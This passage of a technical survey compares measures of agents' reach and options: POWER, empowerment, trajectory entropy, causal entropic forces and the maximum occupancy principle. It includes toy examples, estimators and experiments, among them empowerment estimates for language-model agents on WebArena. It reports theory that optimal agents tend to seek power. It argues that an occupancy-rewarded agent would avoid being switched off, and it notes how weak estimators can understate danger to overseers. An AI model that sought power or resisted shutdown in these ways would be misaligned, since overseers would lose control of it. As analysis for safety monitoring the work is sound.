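Without chance, both measures rise with the number of exits, so they rank the places in the same order. The rankings differ once the chance room is included. A robot there gets the average of 16 rewards instead of the best, so it does no better than in the one-exit room. Adding the chance door to the hall gives the robot an eighth option that is rarely worth taking. If $A$ is the average of the 16 rewards, the door raises POWER by $\mathbb{E}[A^8]/8$, which is less than 0.001. An ordinary eighth exit would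 raise POWER to 8/9, or 0.889.

POWER also accounts for rewards along the way, so routes can matter. Suppose the robot crosses one of two courtyards and then leaves by one of two gates. In the east wing, each courtyard leads to a different gate, while in the west wing, the robot can reach both gates from either courtyard. Empowerment is 1 bit in both wings, whether measured over one step or two. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to argue that empowerment misses some of an agent's control, because the agent can choose the intermediate and final states independently only in the diagram that corresponds to the west wing. Trajectory entropy is 1 bit in the east and 2 bits in the west. If each courtyard and gate has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the total reward on the best route averages 1.23 in the east and 1.33 in the west.

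A state's POWER depends heavily on the reward distribution. If the only place that ever carries a reward is behind the smallest room's one exit, that room has as much POWER as any state can have. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the rooms across rearrangements of the rewards. If a reward function makes the one-exit room better than the two-exit room, swapping the reward behind its exit with the reward behind one of the other two makes the two-exit room better. So at least as many rearrangements favor the two-exit room as favor the one-exit room.

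This argument guarantees only a tie or better. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens it. In a small example, the first proof showed that at least half of the rearrangements favour avoiding a dead end, and the later one shows that at least three quarters do. In the hall, if all seven rewards differ, the best exit lies behind the first door in exactly one seventh of the rearrangements, behind the second in two sevenths and behind the third in four sevenths.

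The entropy-maximising robot chooses its doors with these probabilities. A crowd of robots with random goals, each pursuing its own goal perfectly, would therefore spread out over the building just like a single robot that is trying to be unpredictable. This no longer holds with the chance door, which is the best choice for only about one reward function in 86, but which the entropy-maximising robot takes 16 times in 23.

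The door with more POWER behind it isn't always the best choice for most goals. Suppose a short passage leads to two exits, and a longer corridor leads to the same two exits and a third. The corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and the passage 2/3. But a robot with even a slight preference for arriving early takes the corridor only if the third exit is the best, which is true for one reward function in three. Turner and colleagues give an example with these numbers to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER.

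### Entropy as the value of flexibility

The resemblance between the crowd and the single robot comes from a known property of the *Gumbel distribution*, a curve with a long right tail that statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. A Gumbel variable $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and standard scale satisfies

$$\Pr(\varepsilon\le x)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x+c)}\big),$$

where $c\approx0.577$ is Euler's constant.

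Suppose action $a$ leads to a future worth $h_a$ and also carries its own independent Gumbel reward $\varepsilon_a$. The agent sees these rewards when it arrives in the state and takes the action with the highest total. The chance that no total exceeds $x$ is the product of the separate chances:

$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-h_a+c)}\big)=\exp\!\Big(-e^{-(x+c)}\sum_a e^{h_a}\Big)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-\log Z+c)}\big),\qquad Z=\sum_a e^{h_a}.$$

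This is the same Gumbel curve, moved to the right by $\log Z$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\,(h_a+\varepsilon_a)\Big]=\log\sum_a e^{h_a},$$

and the agent takes action $a$ with probability $e^{h_a}/Z$. The right-hand side is the formula for the largest entropy from a state, and the probabilities are those of the softmax policy.

In the original hall, the robot learns the reward for each door when it stands in front of the doors, and the reward for each exit when it enters a room. The one-exit room is worth zero, since its only reward averages zero. The two-exit room is worth $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because the robot sees both rewards before choosing and can take the larger. The hall is worth $\log 7$, or 1.95 nats, which is the same 2.81 bits as before.

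We get the same $\log 7$ if we give each complete trajectory one Gumbel reward and let the robot know all seven rewards in advance. In the hall, both POWER and trajectory entropy are therefore the expected best of seven independent rewards, uniform for POWER and Gumbel for trajectory entropy. Each doubling of the number of exits adds one bit to trajectory entropy, because Gumbel rewards have no upper limit. Uniform rewards do, so extra exits soon add little to POWER, and going from 64 to 128 raises it by less than 0.008.

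This interpretation doesn't cover environment noise. The recursion adds to $h_a$ the surprise of the environment's response, as if the robot were rewarded for unpredictability. Going through the chance door adds $\log 16$, or 2.77 nats, which has nothing to do with flexibility. So only the part of trajectory entropy that comes from the agent's actions measures the value of staying flexible, and only for this one distribution of rewards. In the action-state recursion, each button has its own reward even if another button has the same effect. The one-exit room with four buttons therefore scores 2 bits, because the robot can choose the button with the highest reward.

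The idea that people value options because they don't yet know what they will want is older than these measures. In 1979, the economist David Kreps studied choices between menus from which a person will pick one item later. Under mild conditions, someone who never minds a longer menu acts as though valuing a menu $M$ at

$$\sum_k \max_{x\in M}U_k(x),$$

where each $k$ is a taste the person might turn out to have. POWER has this form, with reward functions as tastes. So does Nehring and Puppe's diversity, if each attribute is a taste that any item with the attribute satisfies completely. In Kreps's formula, an item that is never the favourite adds nothing. But with Gumbel rewards, every item is the favourite some of the time, including a flooded cellar, so every item counts.

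Economists also use the Gumbel recursion to study real decisions, in what they call the *dynamic logit model*. John Rust's well-known application from 1987 concerns a maintenance manager who decides when to replace the engines of city buses. The random rewards stand for whatever the manager knows and the economist doesn't. The model's value function is

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big(u(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\Big),$$

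up to a constant. The new term, $u(s,a)$, is the known benefit or cost of the action. If we set it to zero everywhere and remove the discount, we are left with the action part of trajectory entropy.

### Stakes, other people and effort

Without $u$, the measure doesn't include the stakes. The one bit in a two-exit room may be a choice between two ends of a lawn or between a lawn and a minefield. With $u$ included, an exit that is 5 nats worse than the others adds $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, to the sum instead of 1. Mathematically, this is a reference prior with a weight of $e^u$. Flexibility can also add little value, because the Gumbel rewards typically differ by only a nat or two. If the known stakes run into the hundreds of nats, the number of options hardly affects the total.

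Even without known stakes, the shape of the reward distribution can reverse a ranking. Suppose a lift takes the robot at random to a room with one exit or a room with 64. The lift's maximum trajectory entropy is 4 bits, including 1 bit of noise from the lift's random choice. The four-exit room has only 2 bits, so it ranks lower even if we ignore the noise. It ranks higher by POWER, at 0.80 against 0.74, because rewards have a ceiling and the 64 exits can't make up for the risk of having only one. A ceiling isn't obviously right for a danger signal. If one exit in a thousand leads to something much worse than the rest, a room with a thousand exits deserves more attention than its POWER under uniform rewards would suggest.

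What one person can do depends on how others respond, which complicates every count of options. *Measuring Freedom in Games* (Rommeswinkel, 2021) gives the example of the segregated buses of Montgomery, Alabama. A driver tells a black passenger to give up her seat to a white passenger. She can yield or refuse. If she refuses, the driver can obey the law and let her sit, or he can call the police, in which case she is arrested and loses her job.

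Counting from the driver's demand, the passenger's maximum trajectory entropy is 1 bit whether he always lets her sit or always calls the police. If he does each half the time, it rises to $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, so arbitrary treatment makes her look freer. With independent uniform rewards, POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.65 when the driver becomes arbitrary, as it should. But POWER is also the same for a driver who always lets her sit and one who always calls the police, because on average these rewards make arrest no worse than keeping her seat.

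Rommeswinkel instead measures the mutual information between the strategies people actually use and the outcomes they get. This has the same form as empowerment, but without the maximisation, and it equals Suppes's entropy when people fully control their outcomes. Only a handful of women refused to give up their seats. If one passenger in a hundred refuses and the driver always calls the police, the measure is 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit if half refuse and the driver always lets them sit. The threat therefore lowers the measure by changing how passengers behave. But the measure would be just as low if 99 passengers in a hundred preferred to stand, so interpreting it requires finding out why they yield.

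Trajectory entropy also doesn't account for effort. A trajectory that takes a hundred precise movements counts as much as one that takes a single push. Turner and colleagues discuss an extreme case of this for POWER. You could choose a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They describe an agent with an astronomical number of actions. In one state, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In a second state, two special actions each lead to a different end state, and all the rest lead to a third. With uniform rewards, POWER is higher in the second state (3/4 against 2/3), and so is trajectory entropy (1.58 bits against 1). But an agent that has to find the two special actions by trial and error will almost certainly never find them, so in practice it has more choice in the first state.

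They suggest replacing the optimal policy in the definition with the best policy the agent knows for each goal. In their example, the agent starts one step before these two states, and there are five end states. Its POWER at the starting state is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. Maximum trajectory entropy doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so it is $\log_2 5$, or 2.32 bits, from the beginning.

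## Can the measures be estimated in large environments?

The exact recursion makes one pass over all combinations of state, action and next state. This is quick for the hall, but every object that can change multiplies the number of states. If the robot could also switch 40 lamps on and off, the model would need $2^{40}$ states for each place, or about a trillion. That is too many to list, and outside a simulator the transition probabilities are also unknown.

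Empowerment has a similar problem. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give the complexity of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm as $N^K S^2$ for $N$ actions, plans of $K$ steps and $S$ states. With five actions, five steps and 400 places, that is about half a billion operations. Adding one movable box multiplies the number of states by nearly 400 and the number of operations by nearly 160,000. Mylonas points out that the algorithm can treat each state without the values of neighbouring states. This helps if you want to score only one state, but the calculation for one state doesn't shorten the calculation for the next.

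### What an agent can learn from experience

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a list of transitions, because the agent adjusts its estimates by acting and observing what happens. In *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, it gets a bonus for unpredictable actions on top of its ordinary reward. If we set the ordinary reward to zero, the value it learns is the action part of trajectory entropy. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because they affect this value only through the average value of the next state. It can estimate that average by taking an action several times and averaging the values of the states it reaches.

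The noise part is harder to estimate, because the surprise $-\log p(s'\mid s,a)$ depends on the transition probability. After one trip through the chance door, the robot knows the outcome but not how likely it was. If it makes four trips and sees four different outcomes, the estimate from the frequencies is 2 bits of noise, but the true figure is 4 bits. This is why Dima and colleagues warn that a system would have to learn the transition probabilities as well. The system also can't learn the two parts separately and add them up, because the policy that maximises trajectory entropy favours noisy actions and so depends on the noise.

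The part that is easy to learn has the same weakness as the action-state recursion. If the same four actions are available in every state, that part depends only on how long the process lasts, even in a highly random environment.

To find out which buttons matter, the learner can train a second program to predict the action from the states before and after it. If all four buttons open the same exit, the program's predictions are no better than chance, and the learner subtracts 2 bits from the entropy of the actions. The remainder is the information the action carries about the next state. Adding the entropy due to noise gives the entropy of the next state, but the learner still needs a model of the probabilities to estimate the noise.

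Errors in that model affect the score. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that they may lead an agent to favour states where its own intervention increases uncertainty. If the learner measures noise by how improbable real outcomes are under its model, a poor model overstates the noise on average. An overseer who uses the score as a danger signal might accept this, since it raises the score of states that the model predicts poorly.

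### Guessing the plan from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende used such a guessing program to estimate empowerment without transition probabilities. The agent picks a plan $A$, carries it out and observes the final state $S'$. A neural network, the *decoder*, then gives a probability $q(A\mid s,S')$ to each plan that could have led there. However good or bad the decoder is,

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A\mid s,S')\big].$$

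The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound* on the mutual information. Improving the decoder raises the bound, and the two are equal when the decoder's probabilities are correct. The agent also adjusts how often it tries each plan, to make the bound as large as possible.

Suppose the robot in the hall tries its seven plans equally often. A perfect decoder gives an estimate of 2.81 bits. A decoder that has learned to tell the rooms apart, but not the exits, gives 1.38 bits. An untrained decoder that gives every plan equal probability yields zero, although the robot can reach the same number of places in all three cases.

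Mohamed and Rezende tested the method on small room layouts, where they could also calculate the exact values. Their network took only 20 by 20 pixel images as input and used a horizon of five steps. In a two-room layout, the correlation between its estimates and the exact values was 1.00 to two decimal places. They then applied the method to scenes with flowing lava or a predator, which have too many states for the exact calculation.

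A lower bound works well for an agent that is looking for high-scoring states, because the agent only needs to know which states score highest. It is riskier as a warning, because a weak decoder can make the estimate low even when the situation is unsafe. For example, the estimate will be low if the decoder can't distinguish the controls of a reactor from a row of light switches.

Better decoders don't fully solve this problem. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that if a lower bound on entropy or mutual information has to hold with high confidence for every possible distribution, it can't grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Suppose a robot runs a thousand trials and gets a thousand different outcomes. We couldn't tell from these trials whether there are a million equally likely outcomes or a billion billion. *Wasserstein Dependency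 Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that the number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with the information. By its formula, certifying 40 bits would take about a trillion samples. The control room with a thousand switches has 1,000 bits, and no experiment could certify that many without further assumptions about how the switches work.

An overseer might prefer an upper bound. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses the entropy of the action, because an action can't carry more information about the future than its own entropy. But like the action-state recursion, this bound stays high in the bare corridor.

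Both measures also involve a maximum over policies, and a learning agent may not find the best policy. Some methods therefore train the agent to learn a set of *skills*, which are ways of behaving that lead to recognisably different results. Skills that the agent never discovers don't count towards its score. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) learns skills using a model that predicts a compact summary of what comes next, and finds sets of skills as large as those from a leading method that needs a simulator. It covers only short horizons and leaves longer ones to future work.

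### Drones, pendulums and other continuous systems

If a drone's motors respond perfectly, each slightly different command takes it to a slightly different place. Its altitude alone could then encode any amount of information, so its channel capacity is infinite in every state and can't be used to rank states.

Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, solve this by imagining a little random noise in the outcome, with the same standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in every state. Once we know the action, the only remaining uncertainty is the noise, so for small $\varepsilon$

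$$C(s)\approx\max_{p(a)}h(S'\mid s)-\log\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a continuous quantity. The last term is the same for every state. Making the noise smaller raises all scores equally and leaves their order unchanged, so maximising capacity comes to the same thing as maximising the entropy of the outcome. That entropy is largest when the agent spreads its outcomes evenly over everything it can reach. Daubt and Redder therefore redefine empowerment for such agents as the logarithm of the volume of the reachable set.

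For the two dials that control a blinking lamp, with a reading error of 0.01 seconds, the fast dial, which has a range of 2 seconds, scores about 5.60 bits, and the slow dial, which has a range of 5 seconds, scores about 6.92. Reducing the error to 0.001 seconds adds 3.32 bits to each score. But if the error is constant in blinks per second instead of seconds, the fast dial scores higher. The choice of noise therefore plays the same role as Jaynes's reference measure.

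C-STEP estimates the volume by simulation. In the drone experiments, it simulates 150 sampled control sequences for one second each and draws the smallest convex shape around their end points. It then removes the regions around the end points of flights that hit something. The estimate can be too low, because a small sample of commands may never push the drone to its limits, or too high, because a convex shape includes part of the wall in a bent corridor. If the horizon is too long, every flight ends in a collision and the volume is zero. Daubt and Redder suggest setting the horizon to the time the drone needs to stop from full speed.

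They multiplied an ordinary navigation reward by the logarithm of this volume, scaled by a safety setting. In 100 simulated obstacle layouts, a drone trained on the ordinary reward succeeded 82 per cent of the time. With the most cautious setting it succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but took 7.63 seconds to clear the obstacle instead of 6.56. The results are preliminary, with no significance tests, comparisons with other safety methods or flights by a real drone. The measure also describes the drone's own safety. It subtracts collisions, so it falls near a crowd that the drone could hit, where a danger signal should rise.

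Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, keep the noise and assume instead that the agent can only push weakly. They follow the path that the system would take by itself and calculate how much each later state changes in response to a small push at each earlier moment. Near this path, the effect is proportional to the push. If the noise is Gaussian, empowerment becomes the capacity of a standard engineering channel:

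$$C=\max_{\sigma_i\ge0}\;\frac12\sum_i\log_2(1+\rho_i\sigma_i),\qquad\sum_i\sigma_i=P.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is how strongly the system amplifies a push in direction $i$, relative to the noise, $\sigma_i$ is the effort spent on that direction, and $P$ is the total effort available. (In the textbook formula, the $\rho_i$ are the squared singular values of the table of responses. Tiomkin and colleagues call them the singular values.)

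Engineers find the best division of effort by *water-filling*. Suppose two directions have strengths 4 and 1. With a total effort of 0.5, the agent should put everything into the stronger direction. With a total effort of 1, it should put 0.875 into the stronger and 0.125 into the weaker, which gives 1.17 bits.

The formula shows why empowerment is high where the dynamics are sensitive. A small push soon makes a large difference to the motion of a pendulum balanced upright, but little difference to that of a hanging one. *Lyapunov exponents* measure how fast small differences grow. Tiomkin and colleagues show that, over a long horizon, the effect of a single push depends on these exponents in the directions the agent can control. When they measure the effect of one push on the whole path that follows, they get a version of causal entropic forces that leaves out variation the agent doesn't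 control.

One test of the approach used a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The controller always moved towards higher empowerment half a second ahead. This swung the pendulum back and forth and had it upright after about 13 seconds. The controller also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a cart, without any reward for doing so.

This approximation measures reach only through small deviations from the path the system would follow by itself. Suppose a small push opens a door to a room full of switches. If the system wouldn't go through the door by itself, the calculation won't include the switches. Tiomkin and colleagues also note that the dynamics amplify disturbances along with the agent's pushes, so comparing states requires noise in the final observation.

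### Estimates for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, and acts by writing text, such as a command to click a link. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much information such an agent's actions carry about later states. Their quantity, *effective empowerment*, is the average of

$$\log\frac{p(s_*\mid s,a)}{p(s_*\mid s)},$$

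where $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. The actions come from the agent's own policy, and there is no maximum over policies.

The EELMA estimator works from records of what agents did. It turns each text into a list of numbers and trains a network to pick, from a batch of 256 futures, the one that followed a given state. The network does this both with and without the action as an input. If the action makes the true future easier to recognise, it carried information about that future. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. Each of the two training objectives is a lower bound that can't exceed $\log_2 256$, or 8 bits, but the difference between them isn't guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound.

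Song and colleagues first used two games in which they could also estimate the quantity by counting. In a grid with boxes, an agent that was shut in scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could move the boxes scored highest. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods, disks spread across the rods scored higher than disks in a single stack. The typical error per state was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

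They then had a language model reword the state descriptions. Counting failed because it treats each wording as a new state. EELMA's error per state stayed low, at 0.048 and 0.127 bits, and Song and colleagues conclude that it is robust to rewording. But in their appendix, EELMA's mean estimate of effective empowerment for the reworded Tower of Hanoi is only 0.025 bits, compared with 0.295 from counting on the original descriptions. An overseer who relied on that estimate would miss over nine tenths of the agent's effective empowerment.

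The more realistic test was WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out tasks. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Effective empowerment correlated with task reward at 0.83 to 0.94 on a code-hosting site, a discussion forum and a shop's administration pages, but showed no clear relationship with it on the shop's public pages. Song and colleagues suggest that performance there is limited by how well the agents reason about prices, not by how much influence they have over the site.

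Each of these correlations is calculated from only three models. If the two quantities were unrelated, three points would still give a correlation above 0.83 about one time in five. The reward also favours agents that finish quickly. On the forum, o3 had the highest success rate, at 17 per cent compared with 14 for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-4o-mini, but the lowest estimate.

Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from the administration pages, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page. GPT-4o with one step of memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.127. The estimator was given no information that logging in mattered, so the higher score for valid details is promising for monitoring. However, the negative average shows that the estimates are rough, because the true value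 for any action is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which can't be negative.

According to the paper, empowerment itself has two limits. More options don't always mean more power, since one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. The measure also leaves out indirect power, such as influence over what others believe and decide.

### Reach or competence

Empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, as Belikov also stresses, so Song and colleagues mostly measured competence. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the agent could still make the same moves. In the games, they also calculated the channel capacity with Blahut-Arimoto. The agents fell further short of this capacity in games with more boxes or disks.

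A developer comparing agents wants to know how competent they are, but effective empowerment also depends on how varied their goals are. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different tasks, so the actions varied. If a robot in the hall had only one goal and so always went straight to the same exit, its actions would be completely predictable. Its effective empowerment would then be zero, however skilfully it pursued that goal and however much damage it did on the way.

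Estimates from existing data have the same limitation. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) compares its method with several baselines, most of which measure the information in single actions under whatever policy produced the data. Its method measures the information in skills, so it includes longer patterns of behaviour.

The login experiment shows why the distinction matters for safety. Without memory, GPT-4o failed to log in on all 20 attempts, even though it had the same page of passwords and could type the same words as the version with memory, which succeeded three times in four. An overseer who had measured only the memoryless version would probably have got a low estimate, and adding one step of memory would have made that estimate out of date.

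## What does an agent do when it is rewarded for its own reach?

Some researchers have built agents that pursue reach, instead of only measuring it from outside. These agents have no task, or only a simple one, and they move towards situations from which more outcomes are possible.

### A force towards varied futures

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated physical systems with a causal entropic force added. For a system in state $x_0$, they define the *causal path entropy* over a time horizon $\tau$ as

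$$S_c(x_0,\tau)=-k_B\int \Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\ln\Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

The integral runs over all the paths that the system could take in that time under random kicks from its surroundings. Boltzmann's constant, $k_B$, converts the result to physical units. The force is the gradient of this entropy, so it points in the direction in which the entropy rises fastest:

$$F(x_0,\tau)=T_c\,\nabla S_c(x_0,\tau).$$

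The "causal path temperature" $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. If the surroundings are the same everywhere, or if the horizon shrinks to zero, no direction leads to more variety than another and the force vanishes.

In the simplest simulation, a particle in a box moved to the centre, the place farthest from the walls. In the second, the force acted only on a cart with a pole hanging from it, but the entropy also counted the pole's motion. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain this by the fact that the cart can easily swing an upright pole to any other angle. They got this kind of behaviour only when the force was strong enough to lift the pole and the horizon was longer than the pole takes to swing through a half circle.

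The other two simulations imitate tests of animal intelligence. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal. It can't fit into a tube that holds a small disc, but a second small disc lies outside. The large disc knocked the second disc into the tube, where it hit the first and freed it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments each have a handle on a shared string. Pulling both handles together brings a third disc within reach, but pulling them at different times has much less effect. Although each disc followed its own force, the two lined up with each other and pulled at the same time. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that forces of this kind might be the basis of a general theory of adaptive behaviour.

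### Kappen's objection

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the force in these simulations should be zero. By the chain rule, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. In each step, the system moves to a point that depends on its current state, plus a random kick. The state determines where the possible outcomes are centred, but only the kick determines how widely they spread. For Gaussian kicks in $n$ dimensions with covariance matrix $\nu$, the entropy of a step is

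$$\tfrac12\ln\big((2\pi e)^n\det\nu\big),$$

which doesn't contain the state. If the kicks have the same spread everywhere, as they do in these simulations, every state has the same path entropy and the gradient is zero.

Path entropy is the same for a balanced pole and a hanging one because it measures how unpredictable each step is given the path so far. An observer who has followed the path has already seen the earlier kicks and their effects, so only the newest kick is unknown, and it is equally unpredictable in both positions. The pole's angle a second later is still harder to predict if it starts upright, since a small kick affects a balanced pole much more than a hanging one.

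We can also check this in the formula that Wissner-Gross and Freer derive for the force:

$$F_j=-\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int f_j(0)\,\Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\ln\Pr(x(t)\mid x_0)\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

Here $f_j(0)$ is the first random kick and $T_r$ is the temperature of the surroundings. The formula averages the first kick over all paths, giving more weight to more surprising paths. But the surprise of a Gaussian kick depends only on its size, so a kick to the left counts as much as an equal kick to the right, and the average is zero.

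Kappen notes that path entropy would depend on the state if the walls absorbed the particle, but in these simulations the particle bounces off elastically. Elastic walls can still affect path entropy if the model records only positions. For a randomly drifting particle right at a wall, half of the possible next positions fold back onto the other half, so that step has 1 bit less entropy than a step in the open. Recording momentum as well restores the bit, because a particle that has bounced is moving in the opposite direction from one that reached the same position without bouncing. Wissner-Gross and Freer define their paths by both position and momentum. Kappen allows that hidden variables might explain the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the results for the box or the pole.

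Kappen also considers shrinking the time step to zero. The path entropy then has no finite value, and the usual remedy is to measure it relative to a reference motion. The force would depend on that reference, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. They don't appear to have published a reply to him, so it is still unclear what produced the behaviour in their simulations.

In the action-state recursion, if every state has the same number of available actions, all states with the same time left have the same score. Kappen's argument is the continuous counterpart of this result. Path entropy can guide an agent only if the number of open paths, or the amount of noise, differs from place to place.

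*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (Mann and Garnett, 2014) avoids the problem by using branching choices. In its example, eight animals choose between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to one, but the animals don't know which is which. For each of the two possible arrangements, Mann and Garnett assign each animal at random to one of the five final options, then average the two results. All eight animals choose the same door 17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent if each tosses a coin. Mann and Garnett conclude that maximising path entropy makes groups stick together.

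The conclusion doesn't follow if the animals don't know which door is better. Whatever they do, each has on average an even chance of picking the door with four options, so the later choices add 8 bits in total. The choice of doors adds 8 bits if every animal tosses its own coin, but only 6.7 bits if they follow the averaged pattern. Independent choices therefore give the higher entropy, 16 bits compared with 14.7. The model makes the animals stick together because it spreads them as if they knew which door was better.

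*Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019), which studies how people and ecosystems cope with shocks, uses causal entropy only to describe how many pathways are open. It describes the claim about how intelligent agents behave as controversial.

### The maximum occupancy principle as a reward

The maximum occupancy principle gives the agent explicit choices, and the number of choices can differ between states. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues define the total reward of an action-state trajectory as

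$$R=-\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\ln\!\big[\pi(a_t\mid s_t)^{\alpha}\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)^{\beta}\big].$$

The agent earns more for an action it rarely takes and, if $\beta$ is positive, for an outcome that rarely follows that action. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of the two, and $\gamma$ discounts later steps. The value of a state is the average total reward from there on, so it obeys the Bellman equation

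$$V^\pi(s)=\alpha H(A\mid s)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')\Big].$$

The same Lagrange argument as before gives a softmax policy and the optimal value

$$V(s)=\alpha\ln\sum_a\exp\!\left(\frac{\beta H(S'\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')}{\alpha}\right).$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ and no discount, this equation is the action-state recursion. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the discounted equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updating always converges to it. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ affect the agent's behaviour only through their ratio, $\beta/\alpha$.

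Their proof that only entropy meets the three conditions described earlier starts from an unknown gain $C(p)$ for following a path of probability $p$. If a step of probability $p$ comes before one of probability $q$, the gains add up when

$$C(pq)=C(p)+C(q).$$

Differentiating with respect to $q$ and setting $q=1$ gives $p\,C'(p)=C'(1)$. The right-hand side is a negative constant, $-k$, because the gain must be larger for rarer paths. Since the gain is zero for a path with probability 1, $C(p)=-k\ln p$. The average of this gain is the entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues require only that the *average* gains add up, and prove that this weaker condition is enough.

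The proof fixes the logarithmic form of the reward, but not the weights or the discount. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that additivity makes every time step count equally, which is no longer true once the designer discounts later steps. With $\beta=0$, the reward also leaves out environment noise, so in a noisy world it isn't the entropy of the whole action-state trajectory. The designer's choice of weights and discount determines whether the agent stays alive and whether it seeks out noise.

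### Why such an agent avoids death

In an open space with the same actions everywhere, a MOP agent wanders at random. Its behaviour is more interesting when some states allow fewer actions, especially when some are absorbing. The state representing death allows only one action, "stay", so its value is zero, while being alive has a positive value as long as the agent has choices.

For example, a robot stands in a room with four buttons. Three of them do nothing, and the fourth drops the robot into a shredder. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the value of being in the room satisfies

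$$V=\ln\!\big(3e^{\gamma V}+1\big),$$

and the robot presses the fourth button with probability $e^{-V}$. If $\gamma=0$, it ignores the future and presses the button one time in four. With $\gamma=0.5$, it presses it about one time in 11, and with $\gamma=0.9$ about one time in 59,000. The robot doesn't need a separate goal of survival, only a long enough view. But the probability never reaches zero, because the policy gives every available action some chance.

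An off switch has the same effect as the shredder if being switched off is permanent in the model. An agent with this reward would therefore avoid being switched off, even though nobody told it to protect itself.

In the first experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put an agent in a grid of four rooms with a little food in a corner of each. At each step, it could make one of eight moves or stay put. Each step used one unit of energy, and each visit to food restored 10 units, up to a maximum of 100. Over 50,000 steps, the agent entered all four rooms, and it visited every location unless food gave very little energy. When its energy was low, it went straight to the food with almost no variation. A random walker starved before visiting much of the grid.

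They also trained a simulated four-legged robot with a standard learning algorithm that rewards varied actions, and set the ordinary reward to zero. An episode ended if the robot's body touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to stay up and walk around, and sometimes jumped or spun. In a version with energy and food, it walked directly to the food when it started far away, and wandered off after eating.

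The modeller still influences this behaviour a good deal by deciding when the agent can no longer act. A fallen robot could wave its legs in many ways, but in this model it can't do anything more. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues themselves say that absorbing states specify what a MOP agent should not do.

### Using options or keeping them

Other rewards also keep an agent alive, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared MOP agents with agents that earn one point for every step they survive. They made these agents act at random just often enough to live as long, on average, as the MOP agents.

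In one test, a mouse had to get food while a cat chased it. Both the MOP mouse and a mouse rewarded for surviving learned to lead the cat around an obstacle and then run to the food. The MOP mouse went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while the other mouse went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. In another test, a pole stood on a cart, and the episode ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. The agent rewarded for surviving kept the pole nearly upright, while the MOP agent swung it from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call dancing.

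The comparison also included empowerment and an agent based on *expected free energy*, the quantity active inference uses to choose plans. In the version tested, expected free energy measures how far the expected states differ from a set of preferred ones.

| Agent | Four rooms with food | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| MOP | Goes into all four rooms | Swings the pole widely |
| Empowerment | Alternates between the middle of a room and the food | Keeps the pole near upright |
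| Expected free energy | Stays in a small part of the grid | Avoids large angles |
| Ordinary reward | Stays near one food source | Keeps the pole near upright |

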